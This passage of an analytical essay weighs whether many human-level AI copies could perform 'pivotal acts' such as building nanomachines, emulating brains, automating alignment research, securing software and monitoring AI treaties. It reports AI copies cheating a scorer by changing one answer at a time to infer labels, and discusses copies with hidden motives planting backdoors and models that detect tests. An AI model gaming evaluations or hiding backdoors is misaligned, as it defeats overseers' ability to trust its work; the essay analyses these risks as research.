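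Hiring people and machines mostly takes money and management, which a large workforce of copies could provide. Amodei expects AI to control laboratory robots and to direct human researchers as a professor directs graduate students. Copies could handle contracts, deliveries and schedules for a thousand building sites, but they couldn't stop workers from quitting. At Hanford, an average of 20% of the construction workers left every month, and Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project needed about 485,000 people during the war to maintain a workforce that peaked at 125,000.

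Other people can refuse to cooperate. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Copies could look for another site or make a better offer, but more thinking won't necessarily overcome a refusal.

The most ambitious way to deal with a slow step is to avoid it altogether, for example by using a laboratory test that predicts what a year-long trial would find. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter doubted that anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is fair, but the commenter was thinking of AIs far more capable than people. More copies would speed up the search for workarounds that use known methods, but other workarounds need new ideas, some of which might be beyond human-level AIs.

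The project also has to validate any new route. Showing that a quick laboratory test predicts the result of a year-long trial requires comparing its results with those of year-long trials. If suitable records already exist, copies could make the comparison in an afternoon. If not, the project has to wait a year for trial results before it can rely on the quick test.

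## Acts that need new science

Fast copies could do a great deal of design, programming and analysis during a short lead, but some proposed pivotal acts also require discoveries that nobody has made. Examples include building molecular machines, emulating human brains and solving the alignment problem. For each of these, a million copies might finish some of the work within days, but other parts could take longer than any lead the project is likely to have.

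### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky's stock example, in which nanomachines destroy the world's AI chips, relies on a technology that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. Drexler wanted to build objects by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen places, so that every atom ends up in its planned position. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they link amino acids into a protein in the order that a gene specifies. He suggested designing new proteins as the first tools, using them to build better tools, and eventually making machines out of stiff, diamond-like material. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) works out the physics of gears, bearings and a robotic arm about 100 nanometres long, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair.

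Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that such machines couldn't work. He thought that to control a reaction, an arm would need enough fingers to hold all the atoms around the reaction site, and that many fingers wouldn't fit. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so whatever they picked up would tend to stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed separate fingers for each atom, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or crystalline silicon.

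Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to an experiment that settled their disagreement. Smalley had a good argument against one crude design, but not against every way of positioning molecules. Drexler's calculations suggest that the finished machines would be stable and useful, but they don't show how to get from today's chemistry to the first one. In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems would perform, and called for experiments.

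Researchers have since built some of the simplest pieces, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler. In 2003 a team in Japan used a microscope's tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back by mechanical contact alone. In 2013 chemists in Manchester reported a molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order. It took about 12 hours to form each bond, while a ribosome forms up to 20 a second. Protein design has gone furthest. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Baker's laboratory has also made protein rotors on protein axles, but they turn at random because nothing drives them.

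| Stage | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Design molecules that fit together as planned | Labour, short laboratory tests |
| Build a first machine that puts molecules where its controller wants them | Insight, waiting |
| Use each generation of machines to build a more precise one | Insight, sequential thinking, waiting |
| Manufacture enough machines | Materials, waiting |
| Find and disable the chips | Labour, human resistance |

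Copies could start on the design stage at once, because the software exists and different copies can work on different molecules. The next two stages are much harder, and they lack both ideas and laboratory work. Drexler left far more detailed designs for the finished machines than for the tools that would make them, and each generation of tools has to work before it can build the next. If the route took ten generations, and each needed six two-week rounds of testing, the project would take 120 weeks even if the copies thought instantly. Testing thousands of designs in each round might reduce the number of rounds, but only a new idea would let the project skip a generation.

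Yudkowsky's scenario depends on skipping most of the intermediate steps. In the version of *AGI Ruin* on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, he imagines an AI that goes from designed proteins to a tiny first factory, and from there straight to the finished machines. He says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2. That is a fair warning against calling things impossible. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no such collection exists for diamond-like machines. To build a similar program for these machines, a project would first have to make and measure many of them, or find a way to calculate their behaviour accurately from physics.

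Yudkowsky also thinks that an AI able to design such machines would be dangerously capable at other things. He argues that the methods that work best on hard problems tend to work on other problems too, just as nobody could build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. And since an AI couldn't learn this skill through a million failed attempts, it would have to apply what it had learned from other problems, which requires general ability. In 2021 he commented that he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not one designing nanomachines that protein factories could build, which he considered a different order of problem. The part of his prediction about mathematics has held up well.

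Readers of his essay disagreed about how far the skill would generalise. One hoped for an AI that was superhuman at designing nanomachines but no better than a person at hacking or deception. Another expected any AI that could do the design work to be far better than people at hacking and to have a good model of its operators. AlphaFold partly supports the first view, since it predicts protein shapes better than any person and can't hack anything. But it performs only one well-defined step, and somebody still has to decide what to build, notice that a design has failed for an unexpected reason and think of another approach.

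Under a human-level ceiling, copies could choose the route to molecular machines themselves and leave the superhuman predictions to narrow programs like AlphaFold, so no part of the project would be generally superhuman. This seems to be the copies' best chance of building such machines, and Yudkowsky's argument rules it out only if choosing the route takes more insight than people have. A three-month lead still looks far too short, because even a good route would need many rounds of laboratory work. The chances would be much better over ten or twenty years, but rivals would have the same copies and narrow programs for most of that time.

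The last stage, in which machines hunt down every chip, is also easy to underestimate. Yudkowsky himself says the machines would have to work in an incredibly complicated open environment, and that this would make them needlessly hard to align. The copies would have to write control software for these machines that worked the first time in every kind of building.

### Emulated people as watchers

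Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, proposed an act that would not require destroying property on a huge scale, in a reply to Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). The project would use AGI to create whole-brain emulations of people, then run thousands of very fast copies of its best thinkers. Bensinger thinks these copies could plausibly monitor AI projects all over the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He hopes that an act like this would also be easier to align than one that melts GPUs.

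The plan uses stronger AI only to create fast human minds, and assumes that those minds are good enough once they exist. If that is right, human-level AI copies could presumably do the watching too, and a project that already had them would not need emulations for their intelligence. It might still want emulations because it trusts them more. Colleagues may have known the emulated person for decades, whereas developers have to infer a trained model's motives from its behaviour and a partial understanding of its internals.

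| Stage | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Preserve and scan a human brain | Materials, waiting |
| Trace its cells and connections | Labour |
| Work out how each kind of cell responds | Insight, waiting |
| Run the emulation and correct its faults | Sequential thinking, computing power |
| Watch AI projects and intervene | Labour, access, human consent |

Scientists have complete wiring diagrams only for very small brains. In October 2024 an international team published one for an adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of roughly a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and fills around 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

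Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the mouse sample. At that rate, scanning one human brain within a year would take three million microscopes. Faster methods, perhaps using X-rays, could greatly reduce that number, but somebody would have to develop them and build the machines.

Tracing the connections suits copies much better. People spent about 33 working years correcting the software's tracing of the fly's neurons. If the effort grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need about 20 million working years. No human team could manage that, but a million copies at 30 times human speed would put in 33 million working years during a three-month lead. The copies could correct different parts of the brain at the same time, and better tracing software would leave fewer corrections to make.

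A wiring diagram still doesn't show how the brain works. Biologists have had one since 1986 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how each cell responds to a signal. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of David Dalrymple's brain emulation plan, one participant said the main obstacle was labelling the proteins in cell membranes. These proteins control how signals pass into and along a neuron, and an ordinary scan doesn't identify them. An emulation may be able to leave out slower processes, such as chemical changes to DNA, because people react too quickly for those to play a part in a single thought. They could still matter for learning, which an emulated researcher would need.

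Simulations have become much larger, but not much closer to emulating a person. In November 2025 researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate, and the model represented a typical mouse rather than a particular one. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model based on the fly's wiring diagram controlling a virtual fly's body. An emulation of a person would have to reproduce that person's memories and judgement, a much stricter test than making a simulated animal walk or feed.

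Computing power may be an obstacle even after scientists understand the brain well enough to emulate it. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in a 2008 roadmap that emulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if a simple model of each neuron is enough, and about 10²² if the emulation has to track electrical activity within each neuron. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵. At the lower estimate, a thousand emulations running at 30 times human speed would need 30 million H100s, about 17 times as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The higher estimate would require ten thousand times as many. An AI copy of similar ability could need far less computing power, because it doesn't have to imitate a brain.

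This supports a common objection to the plan, that anyone able to create emulations will already have AI that is better than people. If AI were limited to human level, nobody would have that better AI, but nobody would have the stronger AI that Bensinger wants to use for the neuroscience either. The AI copies would have to do the neuroscience themselves, with experiments on living tissue and possibly decades of dead ends, to produce watchers no smarter than themselves.

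Even then, emulations might not stay trustworthy. A person's values probably change in some way over ten years, and an emulation running at 30 times human speed lives through ten years in four months. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation is not a stable end state but might help people build safe AI. The project could restart its emulations from an earlier saved state, as Shulman suggested for his superorganisms, but they would forget most of what they had learned about the projects they were watching.

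Watching also requires access. Even a thousand brilliant inspectors can't look inside a data centre if its owner refuses to let them in, unless a government forces the owner or they break in. A sceptic in one online discussion pointed out that people already have a strategy that would certainly work, which is not to build strong AGI, but they aren't following it. The sceptic saw no reason why they would follow better advice from emulations. Bensinger's plan includes intervening, so it doesn't depend entirely on persuasion, but intervening would need authority or force, which extra copies don't directly supply.

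### A century of research or unlimited retries

Copies seem better suited to solving alignment, because much of the work is thinking and programming. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible for "merely human science and engineering" given 100 years and unlimited retries. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a century in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

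His example of such an idea is max(x, 0), a function used in neural networks. For decades researchers mostly used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers, before they found that this much simpler function works better. Understanding it didn't require superhuman intelligence, but it took a long time to discover and test.

By Yudkowsky's own account, then, human-level minds could solve alignment given enough time and chances to retry after failing. Copies can supply a lot of time. Running at 30 times human speed around the clock, one copy would do a century of full-time work in about nine months, and a third of a century's work during a three-month lead. But the century of science he has in mind also includes experiments, which would not speed up as much.

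AI copies can test a training method on small, harmless models as often as the chips allow, but they can't repeatedly release a dangerous system to see whether it behaves safely. Yudkowsky adds that a time limit or a single critical try would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, even on its own. So a project with unlimited time but only one critical try would still face a very hard problem.

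Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is more hopeful. He agrees that the final attempt has to succeed the first time, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal beforehand from the failures of weaker systems. He also expects AI to help with alignment research well before it could overpower humanity, partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it. If he is right, a large number of safe failures could replace many of the dangerous ones.

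How much this matters depends on what limits the copies' intelligence. If no mind can be much better than the best humans, the final attempt is less critical, because a misaligned copy would be no cleverer than the people and copies trying to stop it. A project could probably lose control of a few copies and try again, but not if it lost control of a million. If the limit applies only to the project's own model, the research has to work on a smarter successor that nobody has tested, and Yudkowsky's argument that there is only one try fully applies.

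### Serial and parallel alignment research

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has argued that alignment research is short of serial time, meaning time for sequential thinking. In his simplified example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential thinking. Ten thousand researchers would finish the first part much sooner, but the whole job would still take 25 years.

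In this example, a copy running at 30 times human speed around the clock would finish 25 years of full-time work in about 69 days, so the project could just fit the whole job into a three-month lead. A million copies at human speed, even working around the clock, would need almost six years. Soares's argument against relying on extra researchers applies equally to relying on slow copies, but speed addresses the shortage he describes.

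The 25 years, however, represent more than hours of thought. Soares thinks fields often start with subtly bad concepts, and that a new generation has to grow up with those concepts before someone finds better ones. If this has to happen three times, he doubts that a field of any size could do it in five years. A new copy would hardly count as a new generation, since it probably shares the old copies' habits of thought, and training a new model could take months. Nobody knows whether people need new generations mostly because careers and reputations make them stubborn. If so, a fresh copy with a different prompt might be enough.

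Soares also observes that leading alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four of them working together don't finish in a quarter of the time. Each new researcher with a promising vision tends to go off in a new direction. If every vision took 30 years to produce a solution, adding visionaries wouldn't help. One reader replied that visions differ in quality, so adding researchers improves the best vision available. Both can be true, since a wider search may find a faster approach that still takes some minimum time. Copies would help with this search only if they started in different directions.

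The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the work. In 2025 he argued that a project should begin with empirical alignment research, where experiments give feedback, and use the results to make AI trustworthy enough for the more conceptual part. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches a plan partly inspired by his. Many copies of one AI model work with people to align the next model and estimate the chance that it is secretly pursuing goals of its own. If that chance is low enough, the new model helps to align its successor. People gradually hand over more of the research, and the plan works as long as each step is small enough for the current model to manage.

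The stages of this research differ most in how well anyone can check the results.

| Stage | Main limits | Can the project check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Improve training methods on known failures | Labour, waiting for training runs | Yes, by measurement |
| Design tests for failures nobody has seen | Insight | Partly |
| Develop better concepts of goals and agency | Insight, sequential thinking | Slowly, through argument and later use |
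| Decide whether a new model is safe to use | Judgement | Not safely beforehand |
| Get rivals to use the method | Human decisions | Only with access to their systems |

### Experiments with automated researchers

Most experiments so far concern the first row of the table. In July 2025 Anthropic tested an agent on a model it had trained to have a hidden flaw. The agent found the root cause in 13% of its investigations. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%, so combining several attempts by copies of one model worked better than a single attempt.

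In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This imitates the difficulty people would have in supervising an AI smarter than they are. The weak model had 0.5 billion weights and the strong one 4 billion, and both had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers.

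Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The nine copies closed 97% within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. They worked in separate environments but shared findings and code. Copies that were given different research directions to start from progressed faster and reached a better result than copies left to choose for themselves, which soon settled on a few similar approaches, such as training the model on its own answers. This suggests that a project can reduce duplicated effort by assigning copies to different ideas.

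The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned old methods while the copies could invent new ones. The copies could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In some runs they cheated by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels. None of the researchers had predicted how the copies would cheat.

The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another of the copies' methods failed on programming. When the researchers adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's judgements well enough. Still, a project would need methods that worked on its most capable system, and a strong result on a model with 4 billion weights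 is only weak evidence that a method would.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering the user and helping with harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours testing training methods on small models, with each test using one chip for about half an hour. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden to see whether the improvements were real.

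The leading method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, after up to eight hours of work on each. The copies overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had only one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the copies' best score came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest, but it does show the value of being able to try many things with little effort.

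The researchers also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the copies chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. The range of ideas didn't predict success either, though it did in the earlier study by Wen and colleagues. This may be because the newer copies began with a survey of previous research on well-studied failures, so they already knew which methods were promising.

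In contrast, *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people still played a crucial role when agents had to create new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two results are fairly compatible, because an agent can discover by itself which ideas improve a given score, but to invent the score it needs to know what is worth measuring. The same study found that agents were not good enough at detecting cheating in research, which is worrying for a project that wants copies to check each other's work.

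In the most relevant test for a plan that hands research from one model to the next, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a test of the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only those ten failures.

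All these experiments relied on quick feedback. With five copies sharing 150 attempts, each makes about 30 in a row. If each attempt took a week instead of about an hour and a half, the same search would last seven months. Chen and colleagues expect slow feedback to be a problem with failures that appear only when an agent works for days at a time.

### When nobody can check the answer

The later stages of alignment research are harder because nobody can simply measure whether an answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. The researchers give the example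 of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether.

Physicists recovered from that mistake because later experiments exposed it. Alignment researchers might not be able to recover from a similar one, because the first clear sign that they had approved a dangerous AI could be the harm it did. Their main concern is therefore that an honest workforce of copies will produce a convincing but mistaken safety assessment, rather than that a copy will deliberately sabotage the research.

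Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption, for example that the model can't tell when it is being tested, then that chance is at least 5%. A million copies could run ten thousand more experiments with the same assumption without reducing that 5%. They would also produce so much evidence that people would struggle to notice the assumption it all shared.

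Bowkis and colleagues think copies' mistakes would be harder to catch than human ones for other reasons too. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones judges miss. Copies may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

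The obvious remedies are to train copies on similar problems whose answers people can check, in the hope that the skill carries over, and to break hard judgements into easier ones. Neither is a complete solution yet, because researchers can't directly measure whether the skill has carried over, and splitting up a safety assessment doesn't tell them how the uncertainties in its parts relate to each other. Christiano's view that checking is easier than inventing matters most here. It is very plausible for a proof or a training method, but much less so for the claim that an untested model will behave well in situations nobody has thought of.

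One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking an AI for an alignment textbook equal to 20 years of work by ten mathematicians as good as Terence Tao. Copies at 30 times human speed could do that work in about eight months. Experts would check the textbook, and the project could reset the AI and ask for more versions. Comparing them would help catch random errors and might make deliberate ones harder to hide, but every version could contain the same honest mistake. Another reader objected that most of the work is puzzling over how agents work rather than proving things, and that an AI good enough at this would already be dangerous.

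How the copies work together could also cause problems. Anthropic summarises a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A project would have to test the whole organisation of copies, not just the model it copied.

If the copies did find a reliable method, rivals would still have to use it. They probably would if it had no drawbacks and made their products better. But if it made their AI slower or less capable, at least one of them might refuse, and the danger would remain. A project under a hard ceiling would need to limit those losses, persuade governments to require the method, or use its own aligned copies to defend against everyone else's AI. If the ceiling applied only to its own model, it could instead use the method to build a smarter successor and ask it to carry out the act. Most people who discuss pivotal acts had this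 plan in mind from the start.

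## Acts that need large amounts of familiar work

For some proposed acts, people already know most of the methods, but nobody has come close to supplying the skilled work they would take. Two examples are repairing the world's software until attackers can hardly break into it, and having governments monitor each other's AI projects under an agreement. These acts therefore look more promising for copies than building molecular machines or brain emulations.

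### Proving that programs are safe

Half of Critch's proposal for containing rogue AI is to make the internet far more secure. This would make it harder for hostile copies to take over other people's computers or attack power grids, and for a rival to steal the leading project's model.

| Stage | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Find flaws in existing programs | Labour |
| Check and repair them | Labour, maintainers' time |
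| State precisely what each program should do | Judgement, labour |
| Prove that the most important programs do it | Labour, some sequential thinking |
| Deal with faults in the hardware | Insight, materials, waiting |
| Install the repaired software | Human decisions, waiting |

Programmers usually make software safer by finding and fixing mistakes, which never shows that none are left. Formal verification can show that no mistakes of a precisely stated kind remain. Programmers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must and must not do, and then prove that the code meets it for every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to test, but a short proof may cover them all. A computer can check the proof, as Lean did with the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

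The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of code met their specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took eleven, and the tools for it took another nine. Few companies will pay five times as much to prove a program correct as to write it, so formal verification has stayed rare outside fields such as aircraft control and chip design, where mistakes are extremely expensive.

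At seL4's rate of eleven working years per 8,700 lines, verifying the 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 50,000 working years. A million copies at 30 times human speed would do 33 million working years of work during a three-month lead. But any part of a program may affect any other, so the effort could grow much faster than the program. If it grew with the square of the program's length, Linux would need about 230 million working years, and the copies would run out of time. Engineers avoid this by building a program from small parts with few connections and proving each part separately. Linux doesn't have that structure, so the copies would have to rewrite much of it first.

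But more labour doesn't guarantee a good specification. A proof that a bank's program carries out every authorised transfer correctly won't help a customer who has told a criminal the password. Somebody has to think of such cases and decide which ones the program should prevent.

### Rebuilding old games

Some of the clearest evidence that AI can do a lot of tedious, checkable work comes from hobbyists who rebuild the source code of video games. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into machine instructions, and game companies normally release only the instructions. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write new source code until it compiles to exactly the original instructions. Volunteer teams used to spend years on a single game. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI now does this work easily.

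Not everyone welcomed the change. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports that the website decomp.dev had used progress bars to motivate volunteers since 2024. Its creator announced the end of its public index in October 2026, arguing that abuse of the projects, particularly with AI, had broken their community side.

A project could also use decompilation to recover the source code of old industrial programs whose makers have gone out of business, so that AI copies could repair them. Attackers could use it to study the same programs. Decompilation is easier to check than most security work because the recovered code should do exactly what the original program does. A fix for a program that has always been insecure is harder to check because there is no secure version to compare it with.

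### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could use them. It gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

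Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
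| Repaired | 629 |

Less than 2% of the possible flaws had led to a known repair. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives an even lower figure, because Anthropic's separate list of individual findings marks only 217 as fixed. Some flaws were also less serious than they looked. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

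Experts also disagree about whether the model was much better than others at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that it was.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports him. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a security flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to thirteen months.

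The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to more than three times the 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found only one minor flaw. This makes it somewhat more plausible that many copies could do this work without superhuman intelligence. Different copies can search different parts of a program, and if older models could have found most of the same flaws, the amount of searching matters more than greater intelligence.

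Skill at exploiting flaws still saves defenders work, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. The same skill can also make old flaws dangerous. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes bugs that researchers found in 2024 in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Nobody fixed the bugs because nobody could exploit them, but in 2026 a team using AI found a way to do so.

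### Would attackers find what defenders miss?

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. Defenders find and repair 99% of them, while attackers, searching independently, can find half. On average, the attackers will still find five that the defenders missed, and one may be enough for an attack to succeed.

But the searches probably won't be independent. The shared blind spots that make copies poor at checking each other's work help the defenders here. If both sides use similar models, the defenders will already have repaired most of the flaws that attackers can find. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates among Anthropic's findings, which suggests that different searchers often find the same flaws. The defenders would lose this advantage if a rival trained a better or very different model.

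Copies could also remove whole classes of flaws without finding each flaw. About two-thirds of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard that have public CVE records (entries in a standard catalogue) are memory errors, in which a program uses memory it shouldn't. Some programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these errors. Translating old programs into such a language takes an enormous amount of work but few new ideas.

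### Getting people to accept and install repairs

If each of the 37,966 possible flaws needed two full weeks of a programmer's time, the backlog would take about 1,500 working years. At that rate, human-level copies running at 30 times human speed, with one copy per flaw, could clear it in less than three hours, not counting tests, if people let them.

Open-source maintainers often can't keep up. Nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two people, according to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In a smaller effort, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

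Companies repair their own code much faster because they don't need a volunteer's approval. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The project could skip the maintainers and publish its own repaired versions of every program, but users would have to trust it. A maintainer who receives a thousand repairs a day can't read them all. If the copies shared a hidden bad motive, they could put a backdoor in every program at once. Formal proofs would help, because outsiders who understand the specification can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

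Owners then have to install the repairs. This can go well, as it did with the PHP flaws. Their discoverers kept the details secret for months while the largest web hosts received the fixes, and the expected wave of attacks mostly didn't come. But when the fixes became public on 21 October, millions of websites and servers still lacked them. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, notes that PHP's developers no longer update version 8.1 or anything older. Owners of websites that run those versions have to move to a newer one, which may break their sites.

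Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks, which leaves owners less time to respond. A project that released a million repairs in a week could therefore make owners who are slow to install them less safe. The copies could test each update on a simulation of the owner's system and answer every question about it, but they couldn't make a hospital restart its machines to install it.

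### Faults in the hardware

Yudkowsky asked Critch whether "way more secure" meant that AIs would make systems formally unhackable even when the hardware malfunctions. His example was Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips that researchers described in 2014. Reading one row of memory cells many times can change what the next row stores. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program wrote, so an attacker who breaks that assumption can compromise the program even if the proof is valid.

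Handling chip faults that people already know about would mostly take labour. Copies could include the fault in their mathematical model of the chip and try to prove that the program stays safe despite it. If no such proof is possible, engineers would have to change the chip. Factories would then need to make the new chips and owners would need to buy them, which could take many years.

Finding unknown faults is more likely to need insight. Spectre, a flaw in how processors guess which instructions they will need next, went unnoticed for about two decades before researchers published it in 2018. Copies could test chips for strange behaviour on a huge scale, but somebody still has to suspect that a harmless-looking shortcut could leak secrets. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, but said the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. An attacker with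 the same limits would need the same insight, but would have to find only one such fault, while defenders have to find them all.

### Watching AI projects under an agreement

Secure software wouldn't stop a rival from building a dangerous AI in its own data centre. Governments could agree to limit how many AI chips anyone uses, or what they use them for, and check that everyone complies.

| Task | What copies could do | What else it needs |
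|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Compare sales, electricity and satellite records | Access to private records |
| Design ways to check their use | Invent methods and look for ways to cheat | Tests on real hardware |
| Write the agreement | Draft terms and predict objections | Knowledge of what leaders will accept |
| Inspect data centres | Choose sites and study the results | Inspectors, permission to enter |
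| Fit monitoring devices | Design them and verify their software | Factories, installation |
| Bring the agreement into force | Explain it to everyone involved | Consent |
| Deal with violations | Assess the evidence | Sanctions or force |

Better analysis can sometimes replace physical work. Suppose records point to 10,000 sites that might contain undeclared AI chips, and a quick analysis wrongly flags 5% of them. Inspectors would waste 500 visits. If a month's study of each site reduced the error rate to 0.5%, they would waste only 50. Studying all the sites would take more than 800 working years, which a million fast copies could easily supply but most inspectorates could not.

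Copies could also design checks that reveal little about a company's secrets. For example, a developer might record what its chips did during training, and inspectors might repeat random pieces of the calculation. If the developer had falsified 1% of the record, 100 random checks would have a 63% chance of catching it, and 500 checks a 99% chance. But the method can't detect chips that the developer never declared. Finding those requires people to count chips as they leave the factory and to look inside buildings.

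Governments would also have to trust whoever did the analysis. Shulman's joint teams of copied inspectors might help if each side could examine the copies beforehand. But few governments would accept one company's AI as a neutral judge of where its competitors may keep their chips.

### Can copies speed up a negotiation?

If a negotiation lasts three years and analysis takes up a tenth of that time, even unlimited AI copies doing the analysis would save less than four months. Governments spend most of the rest consulting allies, persuading legislatures, waiting for elections or holding out for better terms. If one side uses copies to quickly draft a thousand-page agreement, it may cause delay, because the other side has to check the draft for hidden disadvantages. If both sides had copies, they could finish the checking overnight, but their leaders would still have to decide whether they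 wanted the deal.

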